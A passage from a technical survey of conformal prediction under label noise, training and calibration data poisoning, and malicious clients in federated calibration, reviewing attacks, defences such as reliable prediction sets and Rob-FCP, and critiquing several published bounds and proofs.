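This condition can fail for a rare class. Suppose 5% of scans are abnormal, and their true label always scores higher than the true label of any normal scan. With clean labels, a threshold that covers 90% of all scans covers 94.7% of the normal ones and none of the abnormal ones. If annotators mark every abnormal scan as normal, and the scores for that label are distributed as they are on normal scans, the threshold covers only 90% of normal scans and still no abnormal ones, so coverage of the true labels falls to 85.5%. In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, flipping labels from rare classes to the most frequent one lowered coverage, more with HPS than with APS.

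In regression, adding independent symmetric noise to the responses usually widens the intervals, because it increases the spread of the errors. Noise that pulls responses towards their mean narrows the intervals and causes undercoverage. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that whenever noise changes the distribution of labels, some score gives lower coverage than it would with clean calibration data. An example is a score that is low for exactly the labels that the noise makes more common.

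The group narrowed its claim over time. Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues (2023) titled the next version *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise*, and Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) published the journal version as *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*.

### The same number of errors, chosen by an adversary

The 2022 paper also tests label errors designed to do harm. The most damaging version is a greedy search. At each step it looks at the calibration examples that score above the current threshold, finds the one whose score a new label would reduce the most, relabels it, and recomputes the threshold. These are the results on simulated data with ten classes, 5% of labels changed and a 90% target:

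| How the labels change | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random (ideal classifier) | about 94% |
| Swapping the classes that are most often confused (neural network) | about 89% |
| Relabelling the model's mistakes to match its predictions | about 85% with HPS, 87% with APS |
| Greedy search against the score in use | about 85% |

The greedy search lowers coverage to 85%, the limit given by the rank count (90% minus 5%). In regression, Einbinder and colleagues randomly swapped responses outside the model's predicted intervals with responses inside them, rather than searching for the worst changes. Altering 7% of the responses this way lowered coverage to about 83%, which is also consistent with the rank count.

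Relabelling the model's mistakes is nearly as harmful and requires no search. It could also happen without malice, for example if annotators see the model's prediction and defer to it. The assumption that labelling errors are harmless is therefore least safe when the model being calibrated helped produce the labels.

Errors by independent human annotators behaved like random ones. In one experiment, Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on the labels of a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of CIFAR-10 images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%.

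### When a fixed share of the data is contaminated

Clarkson and colleagues study a more general kind of random corruption, known as Huber contamination. Each calibration example comes from the clean distribution with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and from some other distribution with probability $\epsilon$, while the test example is clean. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the distribution functions of clean and contaminated scores, and $\tilde\tau$ the resulting threshold. The rank argument still holds for a test example drawn from the mixture, so

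$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[(1-\epsilon) F_1(\tilde\tau) + \epsilon F_2(\tilde\tau)\big] \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The coverage of clean examples is $\mathbb E[F_1(\tilde\tau)]$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{coverage} \;\approx\; 1 - \alpha + \epsilon\, \mathbb E\big[F_1(\tilde\tau) - F_2(\tilde\tau)\big],$$

with an error of at most $1/(n+1)$. Coverage rises if contaminated examples tend to score higher than clean ones at the threshold, and falls if they tend to score lower.

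Random contamination is mild even in the extreme cases. If $\epsilon = 0.05$ and every contaminated score is tiny, then $F_2(\tilde\tau) = 1$ and coverage is $0.85/0.95$, or about 89.5%. If every contaminated score is huge, coverage is $0.90/0.95$, or about 94.7%. An adversary who chooses which 5% to replace can lower coverage to 85% by removing the highest clean scores, whereas random contamination removes high and low scores alike.

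Clarkson and colleagues also give a simpler bound, under which coverage falls by at most $\epsilon$ times the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two score distributions. At the maximum distance of 1, the bound allows coverage as low as 85%, which is loose for random contamination and happens to equal the adversary's worst case.

They conclude that conformal prediction has some built-in robustness to large outliers, since these can only raise coverage. But they can also make the prediction sets too large to be useful. Even at $\epsilon = 0.05$, about 3% of calibration sets with 99 examples would contain ten or more contaminated ones, enough to make every prediction set trivial if the outliers are extreme.

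Human labelling errors show the effect on set size. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 with several sets of labels from crowd workers. Clarkson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each set, calibrated it with APS on labels of the same kind, and tested it on clean labels with a 90% target:

| Labels | Share wrong | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 90.0% | 1.51 |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 94.0% | 2.00 |
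| First worker | 17.2% | 97.3% | 3.00 |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 99.0% | 5.47 |

The networks also trained on the wrong labels, so part of the growth could reflect worse models, but most of it comes from the threshold. When Clarkson and colleagues corrected the threshold for the known error rates, the prediction sets of the network in the last row averaged only 2.19 labels, with coverage of 91.7%.

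More recent studies also cover non-adversarial corruption. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that uniform label noise causes a coverage gap in online methods too, and gives a method for closing it when the noise rate is known. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) treats noisy or missing labels as a distribution shift. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) examines how contaminated training and calibration data affect the coverage and length of regression intervals.

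### An attack through the training data

The poisoning attack by Li and colleagues corrupts only the training data. The threshold still moves, because the poisoned model assigns different scores to the clean calibration examples.

To enlarge the victims' prediction sets, the adversary looks for training images that maximize the sets' total size, with two extra terms that reward correct top predictions and sets that contain the true label. Each candidate set of poisoned images defines a different trained model, so an exact search would have to retrain the network at every step. Li and colleagues make the problem manageable as follows:

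1. Replace the set size, a count, with a sum of differences between the scores of the victims' labels and individual calibration scores. Lowering this sum pulls wrong labels into the sets without requiring a gradient of the quantile.
2. Evaluate this loss at the worst model near the current one, found by a small change to the parameters. The victim's training run will end at a somewhat different model, and this makes the attack more likely to survive the difference.
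3. Estimate how swapping clean images for poisoned ones would change the trained parameters. To first order, the parameters move against the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned images, minus the gradient on the clean images they replace.
4. Adjust the poisoned images until this predicted movement points in the direction that reduces the attack's loss fastest.

The experiments poisoned between 0.5% and 8% of the training images and changed each pixel by at most 16/255. The CIFAR-10 attacks were designed to cause overconfidence, and so smaller sets. With HPS and 2% of the images poisoned, the victims' sets shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to barely more than one. Poisoning 0.5% of the images shrank the sets by 36% to 38%. Random noise in place of the optimized changes also shrank them, though by less than 32%, so the design of the attack accounts for only part of the reduction. The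 first-order method took 13 to 19 minutes. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that Li and colleagues adapted, took four to eight hours and achieved smaller reductions.

They also tried three defences against ordinary poisoning, again with 2% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned. The table gives the reduction in the victims' set size:

| Defence | HPS | APS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 47% | 49% |
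| MaxUp (trains on the worst of several random augmentations) | 34% | 32% | 26% |
| Adversarial training on poisoned data | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| EPIC (removes suspicious examples during training) | 38% | 33% | 38% |

No defence stopped the attack, but adversarial training on poisoned data halved its effect on RSCP, so Li and colleagues' description of existing defences as ineffective is too strong for that method. Without a defence in training, RSCP's prediction sets shrank as much as those of the standard scores. RSCP's guarantee concerns how far an altered test input can move the score of a fixed model, whereas this attack changes the model.

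## Prediction sets that tolerate poisoned data

If an adversary has changed up to $k$ calibration examples, the clean calibration set is one of the sets that differ from the observed one in at most $k$ places. Zargarbashi and colleagues find the highest threshold that any of these sets would give and use that threshold.

### The most cautious threshold

Write $Q$ for the usual conformal quantile, the $m$-th smallest of $n$ scores with $m = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. If the adversary may have altered features, the defender observes examples $(\tilde x_i, y_i)$ and solves

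$$\bar\tau = \max_{z_1, \dots, z_n} Q\big(\{S(z_i, y_i)\}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \in B^{-1}(\tilde x_i), \quad \#\{i : z_i \ne \tilde x_i\} \le k .$$

If it may have altered labels, the inputs stay fixed and the search runs over labels instead:

$$\bar\tau = \max_{z_1, \dots, z_n} Q\big(\{S(x_i, z_i)\}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\{i : z_i \ne \tilde y_i\} \le k .$$

Coverage holds because the clean calibration set satisfies the constraints, so $\bar\tau$ is at least the clean threshold $\tau$. The prediction set $\{y : S(x, y) \le \bar\tau\}$ therefore contains every label that a cleanly calibrated predictor would return, and it covers the true label at least as often.

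The feature problem is hard to solve directly because each $z_i$ is a whole image. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the image with its score $s_i$, which may take any value between certified bounds $S_i^{\downarrow}$ and $S_i^{\uparrow}$, such as those from CAS. This can only raise $\bar\tau$, so the guarantee survives. Two yes-or-no questions remain for each example: whether its score is at least the threshold $q$, and whether it differs from the observed score $\tilde s_i$. In terms of nonconformity scores, the program becomes

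$$\begin{aligned} \max\ q \quad \text{subject to} \quad & S_i^{\downarrow} \le s_i \le S_i^{\uparrow}, \\ & t_i = \mathbf 1[s_i \ge q], \quad \textstyle\sum_i t_i \ge n - m + 1, \\ & b_i = \mathbf 1[s_i \ne \tilde s_i], \quad \textstyle\sum_i b_i \le k . \end{aligned}$$

The second line makes $q$ at most the $m$-th smallest score, and the third enforces the budget. The variables $t_i$ and $b_i$ must be 0 or 1. For scores between 0 and 1, linear inequalities can express both definitions. For example, $|s_i - \tilde s_i| \le b_i$ keeps the score unchanged when $b_i = 0$ and has no effect when $b_i = 1$. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is a mixed-integer linear program, for which standard solvers exist. The feature version has $2n$ binary variables. The label version has one binary variable for each pair of example and label, so 1,000 for 100 examples and ten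 classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues report solving times of a few minutes and leave faster algorithms to future work.

In fact, the defender doesn't need a solver, because the examples interact only through the budget. For a proposed threshold $q$, let $a$ be the number of observed scores that are already at least $q$, and $b$ the number of lower scores that an allowed change could raise to $q$. The threshold $q$ is attainable exactly when

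$$a + \min(b, k) \ge n - m + 1 .$$

The defender can test the observed scores and their upper bounds in descending order and stop at the first value that passes. For poisoned labels, an example's upper bound is the highest score of any label for that input.

Nearly every image has some label that fits it very badly, so under label poisoning the defender's threshold is usually the $(m+k)$-th smallest observed score. With 99 examples, a 90% target and $k = 5$, the defender uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Coverage is then 95% if nobody has tampered with the data.

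This caution helps an adversary who wants large sets. The adversary now needs to replace only five of the 99 scores with huge ones, instead of ten, to make every set contain every label, because the 95th smallest observed score is then one of the huge ones.

### Label poisoning on CIFAR-10

Zargarbashi and colleagues tested the label program with budgets of one and two changed labels:

| Labels changed, $k$ | Undefended coverage, poisoned | Defended coverage, poisoned | Defended coverage, clean | Defended set size, clean |
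|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

The defence restores coverage to the target and, on clean data, adds about 0.2 labels per set. However, undefended coverage drops by more than the paper's stated calibration size of 100 to 150 examples allows. By the rank count, one changed label can then lower average coverage by at most one percentage point and two by at most two, but the table shows drops of 2.5 and 3.8 points. The increases in defended coverage on clean data, 1.9 and 2.6 points, also exceed those limits. A calibration set of about 40 examples would fit all four figures, so this experiment may have used a smaller set than the paper describes.

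The discrepancy affects how serious the attack looks. With 150 calibration examples, a single adversarial label lowers coverage by less than 0.7 points, while coverage varies by more than two points between clean calibration sets.

### Altered features, in a few examples or all of them

The feature experiments used CIFAR-10 and noise-averaged scores with $\sigma = 0.25$. To poison the data, Zargarbashi and colleagues ran PGD on every calibration image, then used the same kind of program to choose which altered images to keep. The coverage of undefended sets fell slightly when the adversary had a small budget and substantially when it could alter every image. The defended sets kept their coverage in both cases.

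The defence had the following coverage and average set sizes, without and with a correction for estimating the scores from a finite number of noise samples:

| Radius | Images the adversary may alter | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 94.5%, 1.83 | 94.6%, 1.84 |
| 0.12 | all | 96.3%, 2.47 | 97.7%, 3.17 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 94.0%, 1.75 | 94.0%, 1.76 |
| 0.25 | all | 98.7%, 4.48 | 99.6%, 7.32 |

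If the adversary can alter only three calibration images, the radius hardly matters, because three changes of any size can move the threshold by at most three ranks. If it can alter all of them, only the radius limits the damage. Every score then takes its upper bound, and $\bar\tau$ equals the threshold that calibration-time certification would compute from the same images to protect against test-time attacks. This threshold covers attacks on either the calibration images or the test images, but not on both at once.

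The sampling correction matters much more in the rows for all images. It lowers confidence in every score, even though most of those scores cannot change with a budget of three. The published formula for one part of the correction appears to contain a misprint, since it divides by the number of calibration examples and the proof requires the number of noise samples.

### Poisoned calibration followed by a test-time attack

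To protect against both attacks, the defender computes $\bar\tau$ from the suspect calibration data and compares it with a certified lower bound on each test score:

$$\bar C(\tilde x) = \{y : S^{\downarrow}(\tilde x, y) \le \bar\tau\} .$$

Whenever the clean predictor would have covered the true label $Y$ of the clean input $X$,

$$S^{\downarrow}(\tilde x, Y) \;\le\; S(X, Y) \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; \bar\tau ,$$

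so this set covers it too. The first inequality deals with the altered test input and the last with the corrupted calibration data. Neither depends on how the defender obtained the other, so any test-time certificate will do. The same program can also allow for altered features and altered labels together.

The corrections for changed labels and test-time attacks add up. Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.80, neighbouring calibration scores are 0.01 apart, and a test-time attack can move a score by at most 0.10. Allowing for three changed labels raises the threshold to 0.83. Also allowing for the test-time attack has the same effect as raising it to 0.93.

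### RPS: one poisoned example, one affected vote

An average guarantee offers little protection to a single patient targeted by an attacker, and the poisoning attack by Li and colleagues targets chosen examples. Scholten and Günnemann therefore certify individual prediction sets. Their method, reliable prediction sets (RPS), divides the data into parts, so that one poisoned example can influence only one part, and combines the results from the parts by voting.

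For the training data, the steps are:

1. Compute a number from each image, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use its remainder after division by $k_t$ to assign the image to one of $k_t$ partitions.
2. Train a separate classifier on each partition.
3. For an input $x$, let $\pi_y(x)$ be the share of classifiers that vote for label $y$.
4. Score each label by

$$S(x, y) = 1 - \frac{e^{\pi_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\pi_{y'}(x)}} .$$

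Because the pixel sum determines an image's partition, inserting or deleting an image affects only that partition. Assigning images by their position in the dataset would not work, because inserting one at the start would shift all the others. Relabelling an image also affects only one partition, since its pixels stay the same. Changing its pixels may move it to another partition, so this counts as two changes. Training must also be deterministic, with fixed random seeds and sorted data, or the classifiers could change even on partitions whose data did not.

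The exponential formula matters because many labels get no votes. If more than a tenth of the true labels in the calibration data had none, a score based on vote shares alone would put every label in every prediction set. The formula's score also depends on how the votes for other labels are distributed. With ten classes, a label without votes scores 0.915 if all the classifiers agree on another label, but 0.910 if their votes are split evenly among the other nine. A threshold between these scores would exclude the label in the first case and include it in the second. In the experiments, the formula prevented overly large sets.

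If the adversary can change $r_t$ training examples, at most $r_t$ classifiers change their vote. Suppose that 60 of 100 classifiers vote "cat" and 40 vote "dog", and $r_t = 4$. The attack can then leave "dog" with 36 to 44 votes and a score between 0.863 and 0.873. The same classifiers also score the calibration images, so the threshold can move. RPS computes the range of every calibration score and takes quantiles of the lower and upper ends to get $\tau^{\downarrow}$ and $\tau^{\uparrow}$. No attack within the budget can remove a label from the set if its highest possible score is at most $\tau^{\downarrow}$, and none can add a label if its lowest possible score is above $\tau^{\uparrow}$. These bounds are conservative because they allow a different group of four classifiers to be corrupted for each calibration image.

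### Majority sets and how many points they tolerate

RPS divides the calibration data into $k_c$ partitions in the same way and computes a threshold from each, which gives $k_c$ prediction sets for every input. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets. The required number comes from the binomial distribution with $k_c$ trials and success probability $1 - \alpha$. With 22 partitions and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least 18 sets.

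Changing one calibration example affects one partition and therefore at most one vote. A label with all 22 votes stays in the set after any four changes because it still has at least the required 18. No label in these sets can be guaranteed to stay after five. A guarantee that a label stays out can cover more changes. For example, a label with two votes needs 16 more, so 15 changes cannot add it.

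When the adversary may corrupt both the training and calibration data, the defender counts the partitions whose sets are certain to contain the label despite $r_t$ poisoned training examples, then subtracts $r_c$ for the calibration changes. With 40 partitions, a label needs 34 votes. If 38 partitions are certain to vote for it and $r_c = 3$, at least 35 votes remain, so the label stays in the prediction set.

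At a 90% target, each partition must have at least nine examples left after the adversary's deletions for its threshold to be finite, so 40 partitions require at least 360 examples.

### A flaw in the coverage theorem

Scholten and Günnemann also claim that, on clean data, majority sets keep coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$. The proof adapts an argument by Gasparin and Ramdas from *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) and corrects an off-by-one error in it that would have required 19 votes instead of 18. But the proof assumes that the 22 votes on the true label are independent because the partitions are disjoint. They are not, since all 22 concern the same test example, and a hard example tends to lose many votes together.

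The theorem fails with partitions of nine examples. Each threshold is the largest of nine scores, and each set has exactly 90% coverage. The majority set contains the true label when that label's score is below at least 18 of the 22 thresholds, which for continuous scores happens only about 84% of the time. With 45 examples in each partition, about as many as in the experiments, the same calculation gives about 88%. The measured coverage was 90.2%, possibly because the paper's quantile formula is slightly stricter than the usual one.

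Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that a simple majority vote over sets with $1-\alpha$ coverage has coverage of at least $1 - 2\alpha$, or 80% here. Their argument guarantees only 56% for a rule that requires 18 of 22 votes. The reliability certificates are unaffected because they depend only on vote counts.

### What a reliable set guarantees

A prediction set computed from clean data is coverage reliable if poisoning the data cannot remove any of its labels, and size reliable if poisoning cannot add any. An empty set is always coverage reliable because it has no labels to remove.

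The defender has only the observed data, which may already be poisoned. The certificates still apply, because if the observed data are within the budget of the clean data, the clean data are also within the budget of the observed data. But the two kinds of reliability swap roles. If no allowed change to the observed data could add a label to the prediction set, the set from the clean data has no extra labels, so the attack removed none. A defender who worries about missing labels should therefore check size reliability.

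Scholten and Günnemann tested RPS with a 90% target on the street-number dataset SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 1,000 images for calibration. These are the main results for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned data | Partitions | Coverage | Set size | Sets certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | $k_c = 22$ | 90.2% | 0.94 | over 93% against removals, $r_c = 4$; over 87% against additions, $r_c = 15$ |
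| Training | $k_t = 100$ | 90.7% | 3.18 | over 34% against removals, $r_t = 4$ |
| Both | $k_t = 100$, $k_c = 40$ | 92% | 3.41 | over 31% against removals, $r_t = r_c = 3$ |

Reliability is different from coverage. In the second row, two thirds of the sets have no guarantee against removals, even though poisoned training data alone cannot lower average coverage.

The training budget is also small. Four images are 0.008% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas the weakest attack by Li and colleagues poisoned 0.5%, which would be 250 images.

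Splitting the calibration data seems unnecessary. The certificate assumes that an adversary who changes one example fully controls its partition, but the change moves that partition's threshold by only one rank. With a single threshold from all 1,000 images, four changes move the threshold by at most four ranks, enough to remove the true label from about 0.4% of sets. Wrong labels that close to the threshold should be similarly rare when the average set has fewer than one label. Counting ranks would therefore probably certify about 99% of the sets against removals, compared with 93% for the vote, and it would also work for more than four changes. This reasoning does not apply to splitting the training data, because no rank count limits how much one training image can change a network.

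### The price of small partitions

With 100 partitions, each CIFAR-10 classifier learned from about 500 images, and the average set grew to more than three labels. On CIFAR-100, using only ten partitions reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set held more than 42 labels. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet reduced the average set to 18 labels with 100 partitions, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining images.

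Training 100 ResNet-18 networks on the partitions of CIFAR-10 took 2.4 hours in total, compared with 2.6 hours for training one on the whole dataset. But every prediction requires running all 100 networks. Computing the certificates for the test set took under a second for calibration poisoning alone and about a minute for training and calibration poisoning together.

### Choosing the budget

The cautious threshold requires the defender to choose $k$ before making any predictions, because the sets depend on it. RPS sets depend only on the number of partitions, so the defender can check them against any attack budget afterwards. If the adversary replaces more scores than the cautious threshold allows for, coverage falls below the target by at most one rank for each extra change. An RPS certificate gives no guarantee against an attack that exceeds its budget.

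Neither method estimates how many examples are corrupt, but the defender may know who had access to the data. Suppose one annotator labelled 30 of 1,000 calibration images and may have been bribed. With a 90% target, the defender can use the 931st smallest score instead of the 901st. If the annotator was honest, this raises coverage about three points above the target. A vote among 22 partitions can only certify robustness to far fewer than 30 corrupt examples.

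## Malicious clients in federated calibration

In federated conformal prediction, clients such as hospitals keep their calibration data and report only scores, or summaries of those scores, to a server. The damage a false report can do depends on how the server combines the reports.

### One threshold for all clients

*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose $K$ clients hold $n_1, \dots, n_K$ calibration examples, $N$ in total. The server takes the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+K) \rceil$-th smallest of the $N$ scores as the threshold $\tau$ for every client.

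The clients' data may differ, so the scores need not all be exchangeable. The guarantee requires only partial exchangeability. The test example comes from client $k$'s population with probability $(n_k+1)/(N+K)$, and it is then exchangeable with that client's own calibration examples. Let $m_k$ be the number of client $k$'s scores that are at most $\tau$. By the rank argument, $\tau$ covers a test example from client $k$ with probability at least $\mathbb E[m_k]/(n_k+1)$. Averaging over the clients gives

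$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k+1}{N+K} \cdot \frac{\mathbb E[m_k]}{n_k+1} \;=\; \frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_k m_k\big]}{N+K} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

This is an average over clients, so coverage for a single client's population can be much lower than the target.

### What a few false reports do

Suppose ten clients hold 99 scores each and the target coverage is 90%, which makes the threshold the 900th smallest of the 990 scores. If two clients report only zeros, the threshold becomes the 702nd smallest of the other 792 scores, and coverage falls to about 88% if the clients' data are similar. A single client can inflate the prediction sets by reporting 99 ones. The other nine clients supply only 891 scores, so the 900th smallest score is 1 and every prediction set contains every label.

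With large samples, malicious clients who hold a share $\rho$ of the calibration data and report only zeros reduce coverage to

$$\frac{1-\alpha-\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which is 87.5% for $\rho = 0.2$ and 83.3% for $\rho = 0.4$. An adversary who could choose which scores to replace would do more damage, lowering coverage to 70% and 50%, because it would remove only the highest ones. A client can replace only its own scores, high and low alike.

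Kang and colleagues call the attack that lowers coverage a "coverage attack" and the one that inflates prediction sets an "efficiency attack". Lari and colleagues use the names the other way round, probably because of confusion over the sign of the score. Kang and colleagues say that malicious clients report the highest scores in a coverage attack, which would lower coverage only if a high score meant a good fit. Lari and colleagues use the same names for the same reported values, but in their work a high score means a bad fit, so each attack has the opposite effect.

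### Rob-FCP

Rob-FCP, the method of Kang and colleagues, tries to identify malicious clients and exclude them. In its basic form, the server knows the number of honest clients, $K_h$, which must exceed the number of malicious ones, $K_m$.

1. Each client divides the range of scores into $H$ bins and reports the share of its scores in each bin.
2. The server computes the distance between every pair of these histograms.
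3. Each client gets a maliciousness score, its average distance to its $K_h - 1$ nearest neighbours.
4. The server keeps the $K_h$ clients with the lowest maliciousness scores and computes the threshold from their histograms.

Suppose six clients are honest and four report only zeros. The honest histograms are 0.1 apart, and each is 1.0 from the false ones, which are identical. An honest client's five nearest neighbours are the other honest clients, so its maliciousness score is 0.1. A malicious client's five nearest neighbours are the three other malicious clients, at distance zero, and two honest clients, so its score is 0.4. The server removes all four malicious clients. The method needs an honest majority because, with five malicious clients out of ten, each one's four nearest neighbours would be the other malicious clients, giving it the lowest possible score, zero.

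### The coverage bound

The proof holds even if the server misses some malicious clients. If a malicious client passes the filter, the filter has excluded an honest client in its place, so its maliciousness score is no higher than that of the excluded client. Its histogram must therefore be close to some honest client's histogram, which limits how far the malicious client can move the threshold.

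Let $n_{\min}$ be the smallest honest client's sample size, $N_m$ the malicious clients' total, and $\delta$ the largest $\ell_1$ distance between the histograms that any two honest clients would have with unlimited data. Write $\kappa = K_h/(K_h - K_m)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha \;-\; r\Big(1 + 2\kappa \frac{N_m}{n_{\min}}\Big) \;-\; \kappa\,\frac{N_m}{n_{\min}}\,\delta \;-\; e, \qquad r = \frac{H\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2HK_h}\big)}{2\sqrt{n_{\min}}},$$

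where $e$ covers the error of estimating a quantile from a histogram. A similar upper bound limits over-coverage. The first penalty comes from sampling error in the histograms and the second from real differences between honest clients. Both grow with the malicious clients' share of the data, and $\kappa$ becomes very large as their number approaches that of the honest clients.

The bound is very loose. With eight honest clients, two malicious ones of the same size, ten bins and $\beta = 0.05$, the first penalty is about $108/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. It exceeds 100 percentage points unless each client has more than about 12,000 examples, and getting it down to one point requires about 120 million per client. The bound is loose partly because it divides $N_m$ by the size of one honest client instead of by the total. Kang and colleagues describe their bounds on TinyImageNet as tight, which is hard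 to reconcile with this formula, since that dataset has only 20,000 validation and test images.

They also conclude that coverage approaches the target as the number of honest samples grows, but this holds only if the number of malicious samples does not grow with it. If all ten clients gain data at the same rate, $N_m/n_{\min}$ stays at 2, and the second penalty stays at $2.67\,\delta$. A difference of $\delta = 0.05$ between honest clients then loosens the bound by 13 points, however much data the clients have.

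### When the number of malicious clients is unknown

Kang and colleagues also estimate $K_h$ from the histograms:

1. Start with a guess of half the clients, rounded up, and rank all clients by maliciousness score.
2. For each possible number $z$, fit a Gaussian distribution to the histograms of the $z$ least suspicious clients.
3. Compute the average log-likelihood of those $z$ histograms under the fit, and subtract the average for the remaining ones.
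4. Take the $z$ with the largest difference as the new estimate, and repeat if necessary.

They prove that the estimate is probably exact if every malicious histogram is far from the honest average compared with the spread of the honest ones. In their experiments, the estimate was close to the true number, and coverage stayed near the target. The theorem assumes that the Gaussian's covariance matrix is invertible, but a histogram's entries add to 1, which makes the matrix singular. Dropping one bin would fix this, but estimating the matrix would still take more clients than bins unless the server regularized it.

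### Results with 40% malicious clients

The experiments covered three image datasets, sleep recordings (SHHS) and tissue images (PathMNIST). Clients shared one model but had different mixes of labels, or patients with different sleep patterns. The table shows coverage and average set size for a 90% coverage target. The score is one minus the label's probability, which Kang and colleagues call LAC and others call HPS. In the noise attack, malicious clients add Gaussian noise to their scores.

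| Data | All clients honest | Coverage-lowering, undefended | Coverage-lowering, Rob-FCP | Noise, undefended | Noise, Rob-FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2%, 1.83 | 80.5%, 1.28 | 89.9%, 1.78 | 94.1%, 2.23 | 92.3%, 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8%, 2.31 | 82.9%, 1.76 | 89.7%, 2.32 | 97.0%, 3.86 | 92.1%, 2.62 |
| TinyImageNet | 89.9%, 42.4 | 82.5%, 27.8 | 90.3%, 43.5 | 94.2%, 61.5 | 92.8%, 54.9 |
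| SHHS | 89.7%, 1.35 | 83.5%, 1.10 | 90.1%, 1.37 | 93.7%, 1.61 | 90.0%, 1.36 |
| PathMNIST | 90.1%, 1.36 | 83.7%, 1.06 | 90.0%, 1.36 | 100%, 6.94 | 92.6%, 1.59 |

Under the coverage-lowering attack, undefended coverage was close to the 83.3% the formula predicts. The set-inflating attack put every label into every undefended set, while Rob-FCP kept coverage between 89.2% and 90.4%. Noise is harder to filter because the altered histograms still resemble those from honest clients. On TinyImageNet, noise enlarged Rob-FCP's sets from about 42 labels to 55.

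### Honest clients that look malicious

A malicious client that wants to inflate the prediction sets reports many high scores, but so does an honest hospital that treats the hardest cases. If their histograms match, the server cannot tell them apart without other information, such as a trusted labelled sample.

Suppose all ten clients are honest, with 99 scores each, but two are specialist hospitals whose scores are all higher than the other clients'. If the server uses all the scores, coverage is 100% at the ordinary hospitals and about 54% at the specialist ones, or 91% overall. If the server is configured for two malicious clients, it removes the specialists. The new threshold covers about 91% of patients at the ordinary hospitals and none at the specialist ones, so overall coverage falls to 73% even though no client is malicious.

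Differences between honest clients can also help malicious ones pass the filter. If the six honest histograms in the earlier example were 0.5 apart instead of 0.1, their maliciousness scores would exceed the malicious clients' score of 0.4. The server would keep all four malicious clients and only two honest ones. Coverage would drop to about 70%, compared with 83% without filtering.

Kang and colleagues found no such failure when they varied how much the clients' label mixes differed. Rob-FCP's coverage stayed between 88.7% and 91.3% under the coverage-lowering attack. They argue that a well-trained shared model produces similar scores for clients with different data. That is plausible when clients have different mixes of familiar labels, but less so when one client is a hospital whose patients are harder to diagnose.

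Srinivasan and colleagues raise thresholds until the coverage gap between named groups is within a permitted limit. With ten clients and a limit of five percentage points, their method needs at least 400 calibration examples across all clients for each combination of group and relevant label. It assumes that every client reports honestly.

### Partial sharing during training

Rob-FCP assumes that federated training was secure. PRISM-FCP, which Lari and colleagues submitted in February 2026, also tries to limit attacks on training. In each round, a client sends only a random selection of $M$ of the model's $D$ parameters, and the server fills in the rest with its own previous values. If a malicious client adds noise of variance $s^2$ to every parameter, the expected squared length of the noise that reaches the server falls from $Ds^2$ to $Ms^2$, a 70% reduction when $M = 15$ and $D = 50$.

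The final model's error may not fall by the same factor, because honest updates also arrive more slowly. The reduction also depends on the attacker keeping $s$ fixed. A malicious client could cancel the reduction by making its noise 1.8 times as large, even without knowing which parameters it would have to send.

For calibration, PRISM-FCP filters histograms much as Rob-FCP does, but scores each client by its average distance to its farthest neighbours instead of its nearest. In the example with honest histograms 0.5 apart, honest clients would score 0.9 and malicious ones 1.0, so the filter would work. However, an honest client that differs from the majority in the opposite direction from the malicious ones could get the highest score.

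Lari and colleagues attacked both stages, with 20% of clients malicious. On synthetic regression data with a 90% target, PRISM-FCP's intervals had an average width of 1.76, compared with 2.04 for Rob-FCP, and both had about 90% coverage. The set-inflating attack widened undefended intervals to 7.77. On a dataset of superconductors, the widths were 64 kelvin for PRISM-FCP, 74 for Rob-FCP and 365 without a defence. The gain was smaller for a neural network that predicts songs' release years, where the width fell from 28.9 years with full sharing to 27.6 and varied by about four years between runs.

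The conference version, *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction*, appeared in May and described the intervals as 1.8 times tighter than Rob-FCP's. In the journal version's synthetic experiment, which had a similar set-up, they were only 14% narrower.

Other ways of protecting training can do much better. One is for the server to take the median of the clients' values for each parameter instead of the mean. Lari and colleagues compared interval widths for three training attacks, using the same calibration filter throughout. Partial sharing sent 20% of the parameters:

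| Attack on training | Partial sharing | Full sharing | Full sharing with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.62 | 2.04 | 0.44 |
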